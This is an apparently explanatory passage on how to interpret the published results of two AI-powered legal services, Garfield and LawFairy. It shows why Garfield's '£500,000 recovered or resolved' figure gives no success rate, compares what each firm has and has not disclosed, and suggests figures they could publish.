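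Garfield's totals are harder to interpret. Slaughter and May's *First court case win for AI powered law firm* (2026) reports that clients have started more than 600 claims and Garfield has "recovered or resolved" more than £500,000 in just over a year. Other reports shorten this to "recovered", which is a stronger claim. A £5,000 dispute that settles for £2,000 has been resolved, but the client has recovered only £2,000.

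The totals work out at about £830 per claim started, but they do not give a success rate because Garfield has not published how much its clients were owed. If the average claim was £1,000, the firm has recovered or resolved about 83% of the money, or about 28% if the average was £3,000. Claims range from around £30 to £10,000, so 50 of the largest could account for the whole £500,000 while the other 550 produced nothing. Some debtors would have paid after any reminder, including one the client wrote for free.

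| | Garfield | LawFairy |
|---|---|---|
| Cases begun | More than 600 claims | Unpublished |
| Results announced | One trial win, and more than £500,000 recovered or resolved | One visa approval |
| Failures | Claims lost, dropped or still unpaid are not broken down | Refusals and wrong reports are unpublished |
| Accuracy | No published error rate for its documents | No published error rate for its reports |
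| Human help in the publicised case | A barrister at the hearing | A solicitor for the application |

Bar and Bench's *In a first, AI law firm helps HR consultant win trial* reports that most of Garfield's disputes settled before trial, so Taquidir's case is not typical of its work. A breakdown of all 600 claims by amount owed, amount paid and current status would be more useful for judging the service than another trial win.

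LawFairy could publish comparable figures without waiting for an audit. It knows how many reports it has sold, how many found a suitable route and how many clients it passed to the panel. It could also ask every buyer what the Home Office decided and publish the answers, along with the number who did not reply.
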